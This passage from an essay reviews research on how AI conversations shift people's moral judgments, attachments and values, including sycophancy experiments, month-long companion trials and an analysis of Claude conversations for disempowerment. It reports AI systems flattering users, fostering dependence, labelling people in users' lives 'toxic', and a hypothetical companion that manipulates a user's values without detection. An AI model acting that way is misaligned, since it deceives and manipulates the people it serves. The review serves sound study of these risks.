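Moral advice bears more directly on values than career advice does. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice before judging the right thing to do in a moral dilemma. Only some of the advice came with an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The advice influenced participants' judgments even without an argument. The researchers suggest that people find dilemmas burdensome and welcome any advice that relieves them of the decision.

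In two other experiments, the AI's reasons mattered more. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI's recommendations influenced moral judgments about as much as human social pressure did when they included reasoning, and less when they didn't. Akbulut and colleagues also cite work by Landes and colleagues (2026), in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

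The disagreement matters for deciding whether a change is legitimate, because someone who accepts a verdict given without reasons has let the AI decide. But a person who judges one dilemma differently moments after getting advice may not have changed her moral principles. She may only have applied them differently, or not applied them at all.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested its effect on people's judgment of conflicts with others. In the live experiment, sycophantic answers made people 1.06 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship, on the study's rating scale.

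People also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. This is a problem for the later endorsement test, because a designer who asked these people whether the AI had advised them well would get the most favourable answers from those it had flattered.

The experiment changed people's judgment of who was to blame in a quarrel and their intention to make peace. Extrapolation could correct a person's judgment by showing her how the quarrel looked from the other side. It could restore her intention to make peace only if she still cared about the friendship. A single flattering conversation probably wouldn't stop her caring, but years of them might, since a friendship that nobody repairs eventually ends.

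### A month with a companion

The trials of AI companionship come closest to Mara's story. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional matters or politics.

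At first, people found the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Over the whole month, however, people with a warm version were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month their wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points stronger. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth.

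Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern. The researchers would expect one more person to show it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm AI also discussed emotional matters.

People did not measurably benefit from the month of conversations with the AI. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, and any difference in loneliness and social connection was too small to distinguish from chance. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations made no difference to any of these measures.

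The warm versions also strengthened people's belief that AI systems really are conscious. After a month, this belief was 4.9 points higher among people who had used a warm version. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and could be due to chance. The one-month result suggests that warmth alone can begin to move people towards Mara's later view that switching off a companion might be cruel, without giving them any new evidence about whether the machine feels anything. Extrapolation could correct the belief only with a reliable answer to that question.

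*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another four-week trial, run with OpenAI, in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and separately whether they would choose a human.

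| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, but comparing topics is still informative because the time of year or changes in the news would have affected all three groups. Only the people who could talk about personal matters moved towards AI. The drop in how often people chose humans was clearly larger with personal topics than with non-personal ones, but the smaller drop with open-ended topics could be due to chance.

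These are survey answers, and Shi and colleagues did not record whom people turned to afterwards. The analysis also covers just 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many dropped out or missed too many sessions. Those who keep talking to a chatbot every day for a month may be unusually open to it.

A much shorter experiment by the same researchers had a similar result. It randomly assigned people to share an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. The effect appeared even among people who had asked for a human but were assigned the AI. However, the effect may be weaker when the alternative is a friend of many years, as it is for Mara, rather than a stranger.

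The results on loneliness are mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. They were clearly less lonely than the control group on four of seven days, but the control group also became less lonely, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports other results from the 28-day ChatGPT trial. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

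Attachment is harder to dismiss than an opinion about rent, because a person can know everything relevant and still miss her AI companion. But attachment alone is not a value, since someone can feel sad when a chatbot says goodbye and still think the feeling silly. The stated preference for confiding in an AI is closer to Mara's change, but it may only mean that people found the AI more useful than they expected. None of these trials shows that anyone came to believe that friendship with a machine is as good as friendship with a person.

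### Why weeks cannot stand in for years

A month is too short to detect a change as slow as Mara's. On the invented figures, she loses three evenings in every hundred for each year she uses her companion. Over 28 days, she would lose less than a quarter of an evening in a hundred. No trial of a few thousand people answering surveys could reliably detect so small a difference, yet after ten years the loss would reach 30 evenings in a hundred. The null results on social health are therefore reassuring about sudden harm but provide little evidence about slow drift.

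Extrapolating the trends from these trials doesn't show the effects of years of use either. In the companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points in a year, which is the full range of the scale. Much of the rise also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. If the engagement trend continued, the warm versions' advantage would disappear about two weeks after the trial ended. Both trends must change at some point, but four weeks of data aren't enough to tell when.

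We don't know whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up. Suppose someone has 12 persuasive conversations about the same policy over ten years, one every ten months, and each leaves a residual shift of 1.9 points in her opinion. Her opinion moves by about 23 points if those shifts are permanent and accumulate, but by only about 2 if each conversation merely renews the previous shift. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

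The trials also don't test what happens when everybody uses AI at once. Researchers assign individuals, most of whose friends are not in the experiment, so a participant who tires of her chatbot can still go out to dinner with them. To reproduce Mara's empty table, an experiment would have to assign whole groups of friends, or whole towns.

Some trials have run slightly longer. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) ran for six weeks with American college students who used a well-being chatbot. Extending such trials would not be enough on its own, because people who are still using a companion when researchers question them may be reporting a habit. The companionship trial took its final measurements at the end of the month, so it doesn't show whether participants would still want an AI companion after a few months without one.

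## Observation of deployed systems and of the same people over time

Outside experiments, people talk to AI about any topic for as long as they like, and companies keep at least some of the conversations. These records cover far more people than any trial, including people in crises that no researcher would be allowed to create. But nobody assigned these people to use AI, so it is easier to see what happened in a conversation than to find out whether it changed the person.

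### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* analyses about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as requests to fix code, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,000 on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

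The ratings cover three kinds of distortion. The study's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which is reality distortion. She might know what the forest is but unknowingly give in to pressure to put the economy first, which is value judgment distortion. Or she might care about the forest but let the AI write a public comment that doesn't express her view, which is action distortion.

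Transcripts rarely show a user's own values, so the study mostly measures the potential for distortion. The potential for value distortion is severe when a user systematically hands her moral judgments to the AI, for instance by saying she trusts only its ethical guidance. The study separately checked for signs that distortion had actually happened.

| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened | What the check required |
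|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | The user adopted a false belief |
| Value judgment | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found | The user adopted a value and later regretted it |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | The user did something and later regretted it |

Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for value distortion that the researchers examined more closely, the user typically asked for a verdict on someone in their life, the AI called that person "toxic" or "narcissistic", and the user accepted this. Users rarely objected. Most of these conversations did not escalate, which suggests that people wanted repeated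 reassurance about one situation.

These rates depend on how well an AI model judges conversations. On 50 conversations that people had also rated, the larger model gave the same rating as people 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient standard, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe".

Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the larger model wrongly gave 1% of the 110,000 conversations a severe rating for reality distortion, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the study reports in total. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that small. The first filter errs toward undercounting. In a test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

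Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole increase. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but more vulnerable people may also have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide. The study doesn't attribute the rise to any single cause.

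The limited storage protects privacy but makes it harder to learn later how people's values changed. A designer studying how Mara's attachment developed would need conversations that her company may have deleted years before.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion, and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where the check found actual value or action distortion, but this is almost guaranteed because the check looks for regret. The result for values is especially doubtful because the researchers found no such cases in the main sample and, when designing the check, couldn't find a clear example among the rated conversations to test it on.

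Training an AI on such ratings might teach it to encourage dependence. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often the AI did so. This suggests that such training would neither worsen nor reduce the problem much.

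### A check that waits for regret

The check for value distortion requires that, within one conversation, the user takes on a moral view from the AI and later regrets or disowns it because of the AI's influence. Signs of distortion include saying "you convinced me", feeling talked into a position, agreeing half-heartedly and then taking it back, or resenting having left the judgment to the AI. Signs of legitimate development include saying "I've decided", arguing back, feeling clear or relieved about the new view, and finding that it fits her deeper commitments. If the evidence is unclear, the answer is "unknown".

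This is a reasonable way to avoid treating everyone who learns something from an AI as a victim. Values that shift because the AI corrected a factual mistake do not count as distorted, and neither would Mara's after a winter of arguing about her neighbour with friends and an honest adviser.

The check would also miss the Mara with the tuned companion. At forty she is at ease with her new values, thinks they fit who she is, and says she decided for herself. These are the study's own signs of legitimate development. Like any test that relies on later endorsement, the check can show less harm when manipulation becomes more effective.

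Suppose an AI manipulates 1,000 people into adopting a new value. If 100 of them later regret it and 5 of those return to the conversation to say so, the check finds 5 cases. If a more skilful AI manipulates just as many people, but only 20 regret it and the same proportion return, the check finds 1 case. The measured harm falls by 80%, although the number of people manipulated is the same.

The researchers warn that finding no cases of value distortion does not mean there were none. Users may regret a change without telling the AI, and people sometimes lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. Here the researchers still assume that people eventually realise it, but those who never do are a harder case for the choice of base.

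False beliefs are easier to detect because they can be checked against the facts, without relying on the user's approval. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, and were still counted by this check. Unfortunately, false beliefs are also the changes that extrapolation can best correct.

Regret can mislead in the opposite direction. Friedman's obedient wife might come to value her own time, quarrel with her husband about it, and then tell the chatbot that it had talked her into being selfish. Her case would meet both conditions, although the quarrel may have changed her mind back.

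The measure of potential is more useful to a designer because it doesn't require regret. It is based on whether the AI offered several views or gave a verdict, and on how much of the thinking the user did. But an AI that agrees with a user's own moral judgment doesn't count under this measure, even though the experiment on flattery found that agreement makes people surer they are in the right. Mara's tuned companion may not count either, since it gives no verdicts and only mentions old slights at well-chosen moments.

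The study's definition does not cover her third history, in which her friends stop coming to dinner. Under that definition, a person who values lasting friendships can be fully empowered even if her friends' other priorities make those friendships hard to sustain. The study also rates each conversation separately, so it could not detect a change that took three thousand conversations.

### The same questions, a few days apart

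Asking people the same questions more than once can reveal changes that a single conversation doesn't show. But people's answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them, and *Moral Change or Noise?* measures by how much. The researchers asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes. There were five sessions within two weeks. Each contained 60 of these choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

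When people saw the same choice again, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were least consistent when the considerations favored different options, and when they took more factors into account. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

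This instability made some people hard to predict. With one common method, a model trained on a person's own answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points, but it was less accurate for every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable people also got worse as time passed after training.

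The study did not involve AI advice, so this variation shows how much apparent change a designer should expect without AI influence. Suppose Mara usually says she would rather spend a free evening with a friend, but on a difficult version of the question she gives the opposite answer 20% of the time. If we ask her that version once at thirty and once at forty, and her answers are independent, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that they will differ even if she has not changed.

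Asking Mara five times within two weeks and taking her most common answer would reduce the chance of recording her unusual answer from 20% to about 6%. This is a good reason to take the base over a few weeks instead of on a single day. A few weeks is long enough to average out some passing moods but too short to include much of her slow drift.

Errors in people's answers do not simply cancel out when we add the answers together. In the invented community of 100, suppose that everyone gives the wrong answer about V 20% of the time. On average, 56 of the 70 original holders would say that they hold V, and 6 of the other 30 would say so by mistake, for a total of 62. About one count in four would come out below 60, and the machine would then drop V even though nobody had given it up.

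At launch, 50 people really hold V and the average count is also 50, so the count would show a fall of 12 when the true fall was 20. Noise can therefore mask AI influence as well as produce false signs of it. In a population of billions, chance would barely affect the total, but wrong answers would still make a majority look smaller than it is.

Yudkowsky's procedure would examine a person's mind instead of counting survey answers, so it might avoid some of these mistakes. But if the machine has only a model of Mara, it has to build that model from what she said and did. Even a complete readout of her brain would capture her mood that day.

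Asking people the same question repeatedly also doesn't reveal why an answer changed. The most stable people in the kidney study came to rely more heavily on the factor they cared about most. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they really thought. The researchers conclude that future studies need to record people's reasons as well as their choices.

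### A year with Character.AI

Two weeks is too short to learn much about Mara. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

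People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for company and confide in them a year later, even after the researchers allowed for how much they were already doing so. This fits the idea that an attachment like Mara's can grow out of habit, although people who were going to become attached anyway might also use a chatbot more from the start.

Participants who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Both links were weak (−0.17 and about 0.15, on a standardised scale where 0 means no link). Zhang and colleagues think AI companionship may be displacing human company. But they measured time with other people only at the second survey, so the cause may run the other way, with people turning to chatbots after their friends moved away.

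The study has no comparison group of people who never used an AI companion. Everyone in it had already used Character.AI for more than a month when it began, and half for more than a year, so it has no record of what they were like beforehand. It also measures well-being and behaviour rather than values, and someone who sees less of her friends may still think that nothing matters more than friendship.

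Another problem is that 743 people did not return. The heaviest users were less likely to come back, while people with lower well-being were more likely to. Zhang and colleagues adjust for these differences but acknowledge that they cannot adjust for differences they didn't measure. Any users whose values changed a great deal may be among those who did not return.

Other studies of companion users have related limits. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited people from Reddit communities that discuss AI companionship. Its researchers acknowledge that these users are probably more invested in companions than most, and that their recollections can't establish effects over time. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses quasi-experiments with social-media data, which compare groups that weren't randomly assigned. These can provide the comparison that surveys of users lack,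 but the study is about mental health, not values.

### Separating AI from other causes

To measure how AI affects what people value, researchers would need to question the same people for years, including some who don't use AI. A limited search found no study that had done this. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which talking to AI shifted people's stated value priorities towards "personal focus", but the difference from the control group was close to zero by the later measurement.

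| | *Who's in Charge?* | *Moral Change or Noise?* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | People who used Claude during one week | 404 people who answered at least three surveys | 439 Character.AI users who answered twice |
| How long it follows each person | One conversation | Up to two weeks | About a year |
| What it measures | An AI model's ratings of conversations | Choices between imaginary patients | Well-being, chatbot use and time with other people |
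| Comparison with people who don't use AI | None | None, since AI use was not part of the study | None |

The invented figures for Mara's evenings show why it matters to compare users with non-users. Suppose companion users as a group go from 90 evenings with friends to 50 over ten years, before any extrapolation. A study of users alone would find a drop of 40 evenings. If non-users go from 90 to 80 over the same period, because everyone gets older and busier, the difference between the groups is 30.

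That difference is the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without it. People who take up AI companions may already have been losing interest in their friends. If this group would have fallen to 70 without AI, the true effect is 20, and the comparison overstates it by half.

The comparison can also understate the effect, because AI changes the lives of people who don't use it. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who turns to a companion takes company away from family and friends, though the study did not survey them. Suppose users fall to 50 with AI but would have fallen only to 80 without it, and non-users fall to 70 because their friends now stay at home. The comparison then finds an effect of 20, when the effect on users is 30. Comparing whole towns with different levels of AI use would capture more of this indirect effect, but towns also differ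 in many other ways.

Researchers could learn more by combining the two kinds of evidence. With people's permission, they could ask about values every year, repeat the questions within each round to measure noise, and examine transcripts to see how any change came about. Household surveys in several countries have followed the same people since before chatbots existed. If these surveys added detailed questions about AI use, researchers could compare people's present attitudes with those they reported before they used AI.

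This is somewhat urgent, because non-users are becoming fewer and probably less typical. Even a very good study would mostly give averages, which could help a designer correct a count of how many people hold V. An average would not show whether AI had changed Mara, so the designer could not use it to choose which version of her to extrapolate.
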